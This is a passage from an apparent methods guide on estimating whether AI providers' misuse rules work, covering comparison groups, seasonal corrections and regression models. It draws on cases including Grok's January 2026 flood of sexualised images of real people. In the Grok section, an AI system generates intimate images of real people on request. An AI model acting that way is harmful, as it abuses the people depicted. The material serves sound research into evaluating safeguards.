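For a rule about minors, 18- and 19-year-olds' accounts are a good comparison for 16- and 17-year-olds' accounts, because the two groups are likely to have more similar interests than teenagers and adults in general. But many people leave school at around 18, so exams and the start of term affect the groups differently. The recorded ages may also be wrong. If the provider introduces the rule together with a new system for estimating age, thousands of accounts may change age bands on the first day, and each group will then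 contain different people before and after the change. The analyst can avoid this by keeping every account in the band that the old system gave it, but the rule will then apply to some accounts in the comparison group and not to some in the younger group.

### Harm categories

Sometimes the best comparison is the same users' behaviour in another category of harm. If a rule concerns biological weapons, the analyst can compare the change in biology misuse with the change in fraud. This helps because a new model or an influx of students affects both categories.

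On 7 August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on its model Fable 5. The model had launched with almost all biology requests blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these "fallbacks" by about 85% in testing. The change had a date and a defined subject, and requests about hacking might serve as the comparison group. But the 85% is not a reduction in misuse, because fallbacks are a form of enforcement and the update was meant to stop blocking harmless questions. A study of misuse would also have only 25 days after the change before Fable 5.1 arrived.

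When categories have very different starting rates, comparing proportional changes is safer than comparing absolute ones. Suppose that fraud stands at 20 per 100,000 conversations and biology misuse at 2, and that new users raise both by half. Fraud rises by 10 per 100,000 and biology misuse by only 1, so on the absolute scale a biology rule that had no effect would appear to have prevented 9 cases per 100,000, more than four times the starting rate. Neither scale corrects for an event that affects only one category, such as a news story about a disease outbreak that makes people curious about pathogens but has no effect on fraud.

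### Two Claude models with different safeguards

Different models can also serve as the two groups. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. Because the two models have different users as well as different safeguards, a difference in misuse between them may not be due to the safeguards alone.

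Mythos users differ from the general public from the start because they belong to organisations that applied and passed a check, and many of them work in computer security. They probably include fewer criminals, but they send far more requests that look like hacking. A classifier could flag them often even if none intended harm, and a low rate of real misuse could simply be a result of the vetting.

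There is also no period before the policy change, because both models came out on the same day with different safeguards. Subtracting one misuse rate from the other therefore gives a difference in levels that mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effect of the vetting.

The pair could become useful if Anthropic later changed Fable's safeguards and left those of Mythos alone. Even then, an analyst would have to follow a fixed list of organisations with uninterrupted access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists several past changes in access to this line of models, including an expansion to about 150 new organisations and an interruption under US export controls, after which the company restored access for a set of US organisations. It might be better to use these logs to study what happens when an organisation moves from Fable to Mythos. Organisations still waiting for approval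 could then be the comparison group, since they too chose to apply.

A provider should write down which comparison group it chose and why before looking at the results. With six possible groups, one may well produce a favorable result by chance. Corpus and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance and said where they had gone beyond it.

### Grok in January 2026

Several of these problems can occur together, as they did in the best-known recent crackdown on AI misuse. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. The Independent dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged.

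*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. These figures include harmless images. The reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

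X then limited image generation on the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports an announcement on 9 January. The wider block followed on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes X's statement that the block applied to all users, including paying ones. Between these two changes, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation.

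The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed Grok's images before and after these events. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 53% of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reported that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January.

The sexualised share had already fallen by the day X announced the wider block, so the earlier limit to paying users fits the timing better. But that limit explains a fall in the number of images more easily than a fall in the sexualised share, which would drop only if paying users asked for such images less often than other users did. X may also have added other safeguards without announcing them, or interest in the trend may have faded.

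Regression to the mean is a particular danger here. Grok's output jumped from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000 after a celebrity's joke, and xAI acted because of the outcry that followed. Crazes like this often fade on their own. To separate that decline from the effect of the restrictions, an analyst would need a comparison group that joined in the craze but didn't face the restrictions.

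There is no good comparison group. The publicity and the regulators' threats were worldwide, so users in every country had reasons to change their behaviour. The editing block also started everywhere at the same time, although X's statement included a separate ban on generating such images only in places where they are illegal, which resembles a rollout by country. Free users can't be compared with paying users in the days between the two restrictions, because free users could no longer make images on X. Their misuse rate per 100,000 image conversations is undefined, since both the misuse count and the number of conversations are zero.

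The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, but AI Forensics found that these could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that an overwhelming majority of 2,000 conversations from 19 January depicted nudity or sexual activity. Users blocked on X could also move to the app or website.

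Later data do not fill the gap. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. This is not evidence of an improvement on the earlier 53%, because the two figures measure different things.

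| Who measured | Dates | What they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | People in minimal attire | Sampled images | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by Conger and colleagues | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised men, women or children, including in swimwear | Sampled images | About 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | Images posted | At least 41% |
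| Genevieve Oh, cited by Nolan | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | Images posted | 85% |
| AI Forensics | By 13–14 Jan | People in minimal attire | Sampled images | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | Conversations with a Grok image | 2.94–3.05% |

Measurements from the first week of January, before X had announced any restriction, range from 41% to 85%. Differences in definition and sampling can therefore produce gaps as large as the fall that people want to explain. For example, a picture of an invented woman in a bikini could count as minimal attire but would not meet the definition used by Fontana and colleagues. They state that, without a comparable earlier period, they can't tell whether the prevalence rose, fell or stayed the same. Nine users also accounted for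 about a fifth of their confirmed cases, so the rate would have dropped by about a fifth if those nine had stopped for any reason.

The evidence that the block changed Grok's answers is better. Conger and colleagues report that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis, although it still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. To estimate how much misuse the block prevented, xAI would at least have to count misuse hour by hour in its own logs from December to March, using one definition throughout. A sudden fall within hours of a restriction taking effect would be hard to explain by fading interest, but a gradual decline that had begun days earlier would suggest that interest was already fading.

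## Removing seasonal and volume swings

A comparison group removes only the swings it shares with the treated group. The return to school probably changes consumer use more than business use, so part of the invented estimate of −9 may be a difference between the two groups that appears every autumn.

### Evidence that AI use follows the calendar

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from 7 January to 25 September 2025 and ranked topics by how common they were. In August, programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night, and relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. Over the summer, topics connected with schoolwork, such as science and translation, became less common, while entertainment became more common.

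The patterns also differed between devices. Health and fitness was the top topic on phones at every hour, but work and careers led on computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The most common requests also changed more from month to month on computers, where 20 combinations of topic and purpose reached the monthly top ten, compared with 11 on phones. A provider that changed a rule only in its phone app could not assume that its desktop users have the same daily and monthly patterns.

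The ranks in these data don't show how much a topic grew or shrank. The researchers sampled about 144,000 conversations every day, so the sample can't show whether total traffic rose or fell. The data also leave out business accounts and cover less than nine months. Programming was much more common in January than in September, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues attribute this to broader habits and an influx of less technical users, which is growth rather than a seasonal pattern.

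OpenRouter gives people and developers access to AI models from many companies. The news site Futurism reported that total ChatGPT use on the platform averaged 79.6 billion tokens (pieces of text about four characters long) a day in May 2025 and 36.7 billion in the same period of June, a fall of 54%. Use peaked on 27 May, during final exams, and dipped at weekends. Futurism also mentions reports of a summer lull and a September recovery in 2023, and a Rutgers study of 10,000 prompts in which students' use dropped during spring break and summer.

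School holidays are a plausible cause of the June fall, but OpenRouter's data can't establish that they caused it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, notes that model availability, prices and user preferences shape the platform's traffic. Users choose among more than 300 models, and a new one can become heavily used within weeks, so some of the missing tokens may have gone to a competing model. Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of conversations, because one developer's automated job can use as many tokens as thousands of homework questions.

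None of these sources measures misuse. A summer lull in ordinary use would raise the misuse rate, just as an influx of ordinary users lowers it. Misuse may also have its own seasonal pattern. For instance, scams that imitate tax offices might increase around filing deadlines. A provider would have to look for such patterns in several years of its own logs.

### What plain difference-in-differences leaves behind

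Suppose each group's rate changes between summer and autumn for up to three reasons: something that affects both groups equally, such as a new model; the group's own seasonal pattern; and, for consumers, the rule.

change in consumer rate = shared change + consumer season + effect of the rule

change in business rate = shared change + business season

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

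difference-in-differences = effect of the rule + (consumer season − business season)

Subtracting the business change from the consumer change removes any change the two rates share. If the season normally lowers both rates by 4 cases per 100,000 conversations, the seasonal changes cancel and the estimate is correct. If it normally lowers the consumer rate by 4 and raises the business rate by 2, the difference is −6, and a rule that does nothing will appear to prevent 6 cases per 100,000 conversations. This problem is called differential seasonality. More data from the same autumn will not remove it, because the error comes from the comparison, not from imprecise rates.

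### Subtracting the year before

The hypothetical provider changed no rule in 2025, so any change in the gap between the groups that autumn had another cause. The triple difference uses that change to estimate the seasonal bracket.

| Invented example: misuse per 100,000 conversations | July and August | September and October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts, 2026 | 50 | 44 | −6 |
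| Business accounts, 2026 | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Difference-in-differences, 2026 | | | −9 |
| Consumer accounts, 2025 | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Business accounts, 2025 | 24 | 26 | +2 |
| Difference-in-differences, 2025 | | | −6 |
| Triple difference | | | −3 |

Two thirds of the apparent effect also appeared the year before, when there was no rule. Subtracting that earlier difference reduces the estimate from −9 to −9 − (−6) = −3.

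This replaces the parallel-trends assumption with another one. The gap between consumers and businesses no longer has to stay constant without the rule, but it has to change by the same amount as in 2025:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1, 2026] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0, 2026] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1, 2025] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0, 2025]

The textbook chapter *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* calls this condition "parallel bias". Both years' calculations may be wrong as measures of a policy's effect, as long as they are wrong by the same amount. The earlier year's result therefore doesn't have to be zero. According to the chapter, if it were zero, the plain estimate would already be unbiased and the extra subtraction would be unnecessary.

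The economist Jonathan Gruber introduced the method in 1994 to study US state laws that required firms to cover maternity benefits. Among married women aged 20 to 40, wages fell by about 6% in states with such a law relative to states without one (−0.062 in logarithms). For his second comparison, Gruber used other workers instead of an earlier year. He chose single men of the same ages and workers over 40, whom the laws were not expected to affect, and the same calculation gave −0.008. The triple difference was −0.062 − (−0.008) = −0.054. Its standard error was 0.026, compared with 0.022 for the estimate for married women alone, because the second comparison adds its own random error.

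An earlier year has one advantage over a third group of users as a comparison. A rule introduced in September 2026 might affect that group, but it can't have changed anyone's behaviour in autumn 2025. However, the two autumns may differ for reasons unrelated to the season. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that a triple difference may stay biased if the sources of non-parallel trends differ between the two comparisons. If returning students caused the −6 in 2025 but a competitor's price cut drew them away in 2026, the provider would be subtracting a seasonal swing that did not happen in 2026.

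The earlier period also has to come from the same part of the year. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) describes a related method, sequential difference-in-differences, which subtracts an earlier change in the gap between the same two groups. It assumes that without the policy the gap would have kept changing at its earlier pace. This suits a steady drift but can make a seasonal error worse. Suppose the gap was 14 points in May and June 2026, 20 in July and August, and 11 in September and October. The gap changed by −9 points from summer to autumn, and subtracting the spring-to-summer change of 6 gives −15. The summer rise and the autumn fall are part of the same seasonal pattern, so the subtraction adds to the seasonal error.

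Subtracting one result from another is less reliable when the seasonal change depends on who the users are. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that this subtraction is generally invalid when the assumption behind it holds only after adjusting for users' characteristics. The usual method adjusts each comparison separately, so it doesn't average over the characteristics of the treated group. For example, suppose the seasonal change in the gap is −10 in countries where school starts in September and −2 elsewhere. If half of consumer conversations came from September-start countries in 2025, the average seasonal change is −6. If three quarters did in 2026, the change to subtract is −8, and the estimated effect of the rule is −1 instead of −3. The provider should therefore weight the 2025 figures to match the mix of countries among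 its 2026 consumers.

### Does the season repeat in points or in proportions?

The same eight rates give a smaller effect in proportions:

2026: (44/50) / (33/30) = 0.88 / 1.10 = 0.800

2025: (36/40) / (26/24) = 0.90 / 1.083 = 0.831

effect: 0.800 / 0.831 = 0.963

The rule then cut consumer misuse by 3.7%, from about 45.7 to 44 per 100,000 conversations, a drop of about 1.7. Measured in points, the cut was 3.

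The two calculations give different estimates of what the consumer rate would have been without the rule. In points, the consumer rate would again have fallen by 4, from 50 to 46. The business rate rose by 3 this time instead of 2, and adding that extra point to the consumer rate gives 47. In proportions, the consumer rate would again have fallen by 10%, from 50 to 45. The business rate rose by 10% this time instead of 8.3%, which leaves it about 1.5% higher, and raising the consumer rate by the same proportion gives 45.7.

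The results differ mostly because the starting rates in both groups were 25% higher than in the previous summer. A fall from 40 to 36 can be treated as a drop of 4 or a drop of 10%, so a group that starts at 50 would be expected to fall to 46 or to 45. If the rates had started at the same levels in both years, the results would have been close.

The cause of the swing can help the provider choose between proportions and points. Proportions are better if each autumn brings a fixed percentage of additional harmless conversations. Points are better if an annual event adds about the same number of misuse conversations per 100,000 whatever the starting rate. Records from 2024 might help, but perhaps not much. If the consumer rate that summer was 32, a repeat of the swing in points would mean an autumn fall of 4, and a repeat in proportions would mean a fall of 3.2. Ordinary random variation could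 easily hide a difference of 0.8. If the records don't settle the choice, the provider should report both results. Here they agree on the most important point, that most of the −9 was seasonal.

### Calendar terms

When analysts have many months of data, they usually remove seasonal swings by including calendar terms in a regression. A month term estimates how much higher or lower the rate normally is in that month. It matters a great deal whether both groups share one set of terms or each has its own.

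*Good Controls Gone Bad* (Karim and Webb, 2024) illustrates this with a study of water restrictions in Calgary, which the city introduced after a water main broke. The restrictions mostly concerned outdoor use, so the treated group was suburban neighbourhoods, where people water lawns, and the comparison group was urban ones. Water use was far more seasonal in the suburbs. Shared month terms made the two groups look even less alike before the restrictions, because they understated the seasonal swing in the suburbs and overstated it in urban neighbourhoods. Separate month terms for each group made the trends before the restrictions similar, though not identical.

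A seasonal term shared by both groups cannot change the difference between them, because it subtracts the same number from each. Suppose summer raises suburban use by 10 units and urban use by 2. The shared term is the average, 6. Subtracting it leaves +4 in the suburbs and −4 in the city, so the gap is still 8, and urban use now appears to fall in summer.

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) used shared month terms to study how volunteers' work on English Wikipedia changed after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They compared monthly edits of discussion and governance pages with edits of articles. If all editing slows in July, the month terms account for the drop. But if volunteers put off policy debates every December while continuing to write articles, the terms can't remove the extra fall on governance pages, and some of it may look like an effect of ChatGPT.

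Their long record limits this problem. It runs from 2001 to July 2025, and the period after the release includes every calendar month two or three times, so most of any seasonal difference averages out. The estimated 22% fall in edits of governance pages relative to articles is therefore unlikely to be mainly seasonal. A long-term decline is a more serious alternative explanation, because governance editing has fallen further than article editing since the site's peak around 2007, and the terms spelled out in the equation include no separate trend for each type of page. In a study with only two months on each side of a rule, seasonal differences would not average out, and shared month terms would leave the whole seasonal error in place.

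The version with separate terms is

rate = group level + period term + month term for that group + effect of the rule

The period term captures whatever affects both groups equally, such as new models and news. The month terms for each group remove the seasonal part of the gap between the groups. They add eleven estimates, with the twelfth month as the baseline. With only one earlier year, each of those estimates depends on a single month of data. The regression is then close to a triple difference and needs much the same assumption.

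Sine and cosine terms need less data. They describe the seasonal part of the gap as a smooth wave that repeats every twelve months:

seasonal gap in month m = a × sin(2πm/12) + b × cos(2πm/12)

This takes two estimates, a and b, instead of eleven. A second pair with 4π in place of 2π allows two peaks a year. A single wave changes smoothly, so it spreads a sudden change at the start of the September term over August and October. If a rule starts on 1 September, part of that seasonal change would remain in the rule's estimated effect. Waves are better suited to gradual changes, and a separate variable can mark term dates or a public holiday.

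Weekday patterns are easier to remove because they repeat about 52 times a year. The provider can estimate separate weekday terms for each group from a few months of data, or use weekly totals, which include every weekday once.

Month terms also ignore changes within a month. *Controlling the Weather* (Joe and Uri, 2016), a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, gives the example of Philadelphia, where the average temperature rises from 39 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit between 1 and 31 March. A March term assigns 44 degrees to every day and leaves the 11-degree rise uncorrected. Weekly terms leave about a quarter as much uncorrected. In the post's test, the temperature in Philadelphia still "predicted" day length in Bangkok after monthly and even weekly corrections. Only controlling for the historical average temperature on each calendar date removed the false link.

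The same problem would arise if a rule began on 10 September. A single seasonal adjustment for September would correct the days before and after that date by the same amount, although more universities are open by the end of the month. The provider could instead subtract the average gap between the groups on the same dates in earlier years. But Joe and Uri had many years of weather records to average, while most AI services have only a few years of records.

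### Lee and Wooldridge's transformations

*A Simple Transformation Approach to Difference-in-Differences Estimation for Panel Data* (Lee and Wooldridge, 2023) describes a way to remove each unit's own pattern before comparing the groups. A unit might be a country, a product or a type of account. *A Rolling Method for Causal Inference* (Lee, 2025) extends the method to seasonal patterns. The analyst fits a pattern to each unit's data from before the policy change, uses it to predict the later period, and subtracts these predictions from the actual values. The estimated effect is the average remainder in the treated group minus the average remainder in the comparison group.

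The simplest pattern is a constant. Demeaning subtracts the unit's average before the change:

adjusted rate = rate − average rate before the change

With no other adjustments, this reproduces ordinary difference-in-differences. Detrending uses a straight line instead:

adjusted rate = rate − (A + B × t)

Here t numbers the periods, and A and B are the level and slope that best fit the unit's earlier data. The seasonal versions add a term C for each season of the year, with one season as the baseline, so seasonal detrending is

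adjusted rate = rate − (A + B × t + C for that season)

Seasonal demeaning is the same but omits the B × t term. Each unit has its own A, B and C, so the correction can remove seasonal patterns that differ between units.

The choice between demeaning and detrending can change the estimated effect. Lee studied a tobacco control programme that California began in 1989, using 38 other states for comparison. With demeaning, the average effect on the logarithm of cigarette sales per person was −0.422, a fall in sales of about 34%. With detrending, it was −0.227, a fall of about 20%. California's sales had already been falling faster than sales elsewhere, and demeaning counted the continuing decline as an effect of the programme.

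The invented example shows the same danger with seasons. Suppose the provider has seven two-month periods before the rule, from July and August 2025 to July and August 2026. September and October appear only once in these periods, so seasonal demeaning uses their 2025 rates as its predictions. Subtracting those rates leaves 44 − 36 = 8 for consumers and 33 − 26 = 7 for businesses, so the rule appears to have *raised* misuse by 1 point. This method removes the seasonal swing but leaves in the difference in growth between the two groups. Between the two summers, the consumer rate rose by 10 points and the business rate by only 6, and the method counts the extra 4 points as an effect of the rule.

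Seasonal detrending accounts for that growth. It predicts 36 + 10 = 46 for consumers and 26 + 6 = 32 for businesses. The actual rates differ from these predictions by −2 and +1, so the estimate is −2 − 1 = −3, the same as the triple difference. With so little history, the two methods use the same eight rates. With more years of data they would differ, because seasonal detrending would use every year.

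The agreement is also a reason for caution, because the formula fits seven periods perfectly with seven estimates, leaving no data to test whether the pattern is right. The software package lwdid, which carries out these calculations, would reject this case because each unit needs at least one more earlier observation than the formula has terms, according to its *Methodological Notes*.

| Type of data | Minimum for seasonal demeaning | Minimum for seasonal detrending |
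|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 5 quarters | 6 quarters |
| Monthly | 13 months | 14 months |
| Weekly | 53 weeks | 54 weeks |

Every season that appears in the data after the policy change must also appear in the data before it. A provider with Copilot-style data for January to September could not use the method for a rule that starts in October, however many conversations it had. lwdid's *User Guide* also requires time periods without gaps, which is a problem if the provider deleted the text for some months before measuring misuse.

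Individual accounts are poor units for seasonal correction. Few have 13 months of history, and those that do are unlikely to be typical. Accounts banned for misuse also drop out of the data, and the notes for lwdid warn against missing data that depend on sudden changes in the outcome. Countries or account types can be tracked for longer, but there are far fewer of them.

### How a seasonal correction can go wrong

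When logs cover only one year, growth in a service can look like a seasonal pattern. Suppose a new service has logs for 2025 only. Its consumer misuse rate falls by 1 point a month as ordinary users join, from 50 in January to 39 in December, while the comparison group's rate stays flat. A model with month terms would treat January as a high season and predict a return to 50 in January 2026. If a rule that has no effect starts that month and the rate continues down to 38, the estimated effect is −12 points. Adding a trend term does not help, because each month appears only once and the data can't separate the trend from the season.

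A second year makes a correction possible, but that year may have been unusual. Suppose that, in the invented data, a trick for getting around the safeguards spread among consumers in summer 2025, raised their rate from 36 to 40, and stopped working by September. Without the trick, the consumer rate would have stayed at 36, the 2025 difference-in-differences would have been −2 instead of −6, and the triple difference would have been −7 instead of −3. The correction therefore hides more than half of the rule's effect, because each point of error in the earlier year produces a point of error in the result. The provider should list launches, price changes and incidents for the earlier year as carefully as for the year of the rule. If it has several earlier years, it should show the result for each one as well as the average.

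Some holidays fall on different dates each year. Lunar New Year fell on 29 January in 2025 and on 17 February in 2026, so a month term would place its effect in the wrong month. US Labor Day fell on 1 September in 2025 and on 7 September in 2026, so a week-by-week comparison of those years would match a holiday week with an ordinary one. The provider can add separate holiday terms for each group, or count days from the holiday instead of from the start of the month.

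Months also contain different numbers of weekend days. August 2026 has ten and September has eight. If business use drops at weekends and consumer use does not, that alone can change the groups' totals by different amounts. The invented rule began on a Tuesday, so a calendar week starting on Monday contains one day under the old rule and six under the new one. The provider can drop that week or start its weeks on Tuesday. Reeves and colleagues' data end on 21 July 2025, which leaves the last month ten days short. If every type of page loses a third of its edits as a result, a comparison of proportions is unaffected, but a comparison of absolute numbers of edits would be distorted.

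The correction can also remove part of the effect the provider wants to measure. Suppose the analyst estimates the seasonal change from both autumns, including the one with the rule. The average change in the gap is (−6 − 9)/2 = −7.5, and subtracting it from −9 leaves −1.5, half of the triple difference. Lee's method avoids this by fitting the seasonal pattern only to periods before the policy change. Even then, Lee cautions that removing too much variation can make an effect hard to detect.

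Smoothing a chart causes a related error. If a rule cuts the rate from 50 to 40 overnight, a five-week moving average centred on each week shows 48 two weeks before the rule and 46 in the week before it. The fall seems to have started early, as if users had anticipated the rule or misuse had already been fading, so estimates should come from unsmoothed data.

### Handling changes in volume

Dividing misuse by the number of conversations adjusts for growth in traffic, but it hides whether misuse or traffic changed. If business traffic is steady and consumer traffic grows by 25% a year, the invented rates are consistent with the following changes between summer and autumn.

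| Invented example: change from July and August to September and October | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations | +25% | +25% |
| Consumer misuse conversations | +12.5% | +10% |
| Consumer misuse rate | −10% | −12% |
| Business conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Business misuse conversations | +8.3% | +10% |
| Business misuse rate | +8.3% | +10% |

The consumer misuse rate fell in both autumns even though the number of misuse conversations rose. A provider that announced a 12% fall in the rate would be correct, but readers might wrongly conclude that total misuse fell. The evidence for the rule is that consumer misuse grew a little more slowly than in 2025 while business misuse grew a little faster.

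The table also shows that this evidence is fragile. If consumer traffic had grown by 30% in 2026 instead of 25%, misuse would have had to grow by about 14% to give the same rate of 44. The 2025 pattern and the business accounts predict that same growth in misuse without any rule, so the estimated effect on the number of misuse conversations would be zero. The provider should therefore publish the changes in conversations and misuse beside the change in the rate.

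A regression can use the counts directly with an exposure term, which tells it how much traffic could have produced them:

ln(expected misuse conversations) = ln(all conversations) + group term + period term + seasonal term for that group + effect

Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares proportions. An effect of −0.038 means that misuse is e^−0.038 = 0.963 times what it would have been, the same 3.7% fall as before. The exposure term has no coefficient to estimate, which means assuming that misuse doubles when traffic doubles and nothing else changes. This assumption is reasonable when new users resemble old ones, but wrong when a small, stable group commits most of the misuse and the additional traffic is homework. In that case the provider should also run the analysis on the counts without the exposure term and explain any difference between the results.

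Reeves and colleagues add 1 to each monthly count before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This makes almost no difference to a count in the thousands, but it distorts changes in rare misuse. If a harm category has two cases one week and one the next, adding 1 changes the counts to 3 and 2, so a fall of a half becomes a fall of a third. A count model with an exposure term can handle zeros without this adjustment.

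Changes in traffic can also shift the misuse rate by changing the mix of users, and holding each group's weight fixed removes that effect. Suppose that in summer 2026 a quarter of the invented consumer conversations come from students, with a misuse rate of 20 per 100,000, and the rest come from other people, with a rate of 60. The overall rate is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50. In autumn the students' traffic doubles and everything else stays the same. Students now account for 40% of conversations, and the overall rate is 0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 60 = 44. The fall from 50 to 44 comes entirely from the change in mix, since neither group's behaviour changed.

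fixed-weight rate = (summer share of students × their current rate) + (summer share of others × their current rate)

Using the summer shares in both periods keeps the consumer rate at 50. The business rate rose by 3, so the difference-in-differences is 0 − 3 = −3. With these invented numbers, fixed weights give the same answer as the triple difference in points, without any data from 2025.

The logs rarely identify students, so the provider would have to use country, subscription type, device or account age instead. Fixed weights can correct only for differences these categories capture. The weights should come from the period before the rule, because if the rule drives some users away, weights from the later period would already reflect its effect.

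## Estimating the effect and its uncertainty

The eight invented rates gave an effect of −3 points, or a fall of 3.7%. How much of that could be due to chance depends on the number of misuse cases behind each rate and how far consumer and business rates diverge for reasons unrelated to the rule. Analysts usually get the estimate and its margin of error from a regression, which can also handle weekly data and more than two groups.

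### A linear model and a Poisson model

The linear model is the earlier regression with separate seasonal terms for each group, here applied to weekly misuse rates:

rate = level + week + season + δ × rule + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rate | Misuse per 100,000 conversations in that group and week |
| level | The group's usual rate, with a separate value for each year |
| week | Anything that moves both groups equally that week, such as a news story |
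| season | The group's usual departure from its level in that month |
| rule | 1 for consumer accounts from 1 September 2026, otherwise 0 |
| δ | The effect of the rule, in cases per 100,000 |
| error | Everything else, including chance |

Without a separate level for each year, the model would repeat the error of seasonal demeaning and estimate an effect of +1 instead of −3. The model should also weight each week by its number of conversations, because otherwise a quiet holiday week has as much influence as a busy one.

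Poisson regression, the standard regression for counts, fits the earlier equation with conversations as the exposure term:

ln(expected misuse) = ln(conversations) + level + week + season + δ × rule

The other terms have the same roles as in the linear model, but they multiply the rate instead of adding to it. The rule multiplies the rate by e^δ.

The econometrician Pedro Sant'Anna works through the algebra for two groups and two periods in Causal Solutions' *Using Poisson Regression for Difference-in-Differences*. With the invented figures for 2026, the model starts from the summer business rate of 30 and multiplies it by 1.10 for autumn, by 50/30 for consumers and by e^δ for the rule. The result must equal the autumn consumer rate of 44, so e^δ is 0.8, the same as the ratio calculated by hand. When the 2025 data are included, the seasonal term accounts for part of the fall, and e^δ becomes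 0.963.

Poisson regression can be used even when the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the formula for the average is right and the analyst calculates standard errors that allow for other distributions. *Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data* (Wooldridge, 2023) shows that the method recovers the effect on the treated group if parallel trends holds for the logarithm of the expected rate.

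For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a conversation is misuse, Wooldridge (2026), in *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections*, advises starting with a linear model and using a simple nonlinear one as a check. His example is the effect of a US immigration enforcement programme on whether Hispanic citizens received food assistance. The estimated fall was 1.9 percentage points with the linear model and 1.7 with a nonlinear logit model. Allowing groups of areas to have their own trends changed the estimates far more, to 3.7 and 4.6 points. At misuse rates as low as 50 per 100,000, logit and Poisson models give almost the same estimate.

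The linear model works well when every cell contains plenty of cases and the groups start at similar rates, and its results, given in points, are easy to explain. The Poisson model is safer for rare misuse because the linear model can imply impossible rates. Suppose a harm occurs at a rate of 2 per 100,000 among consumers and 20 per 100,000 among businesses, and the business rate falls to 15. An equal change in points would put the consumer rate at −3. The Poisson model also suits a service whose ordinary traffic is growing, for the same reasons given earlier for comparing proportions.

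Neither model accounts for a changing user base. Wooldridge's method assumes a stable population from one period to the next, but an AI service may gain millions of users between summer and autumn. The analyst may therefore still need fixed weights.

### Why adding 1 to a count can mislead

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice online. They compared monthly posts in 26 advice communities with those in 90 hobby communities. As in the Wikipedia study, they used a linear model with log(1 + count) as the outcome, and they included a term for each community and each month. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes any fall larger than 3.4%.

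The added 1 does little harm there, because the study includes only communities with a median of at least 100 posts a month. Misuse counts can be far smaller, especially if each row of data covers one account or small region, and then the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a region has 100,000 conversations a week, with no misuse one week and one case the next. The logged outcome rises by ln(2) − ln(1) = 0.69 if misuse is measured as a count, but by ln(11) − ln(1) = 2.40 if it is measured as a rate per million conversations, which goes from 0 to 10.

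A rise from zero has no percentage, so the size that log(1 + count) assigns to it depends on the unit of measurement. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that if a policy changes how often the outcome is zero, an analyst can obtain an effect of any size by choosing the unit. This holds for every transformation that behaves like a logarithm at large values, so replacing the 1 with another constant doesn't help. They also re-ran ten published economics studies that used a transformation similar to log(1 + count). In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when switching from dollars to cents, more than doubled the estimate.

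One of their examples is a difference-in-differences study of bribes at the border between Mozambique and South Africa after a tariff cut. The log(1 + bribe) regression gives an effect of −3.7 when bribes are measured in Mozambican meticais and −0.11 when the same bribes are measured in thousands of US dollars. Read as percentage changes, the first would be a fall of nearly 100% and the second a fall of about 10%.

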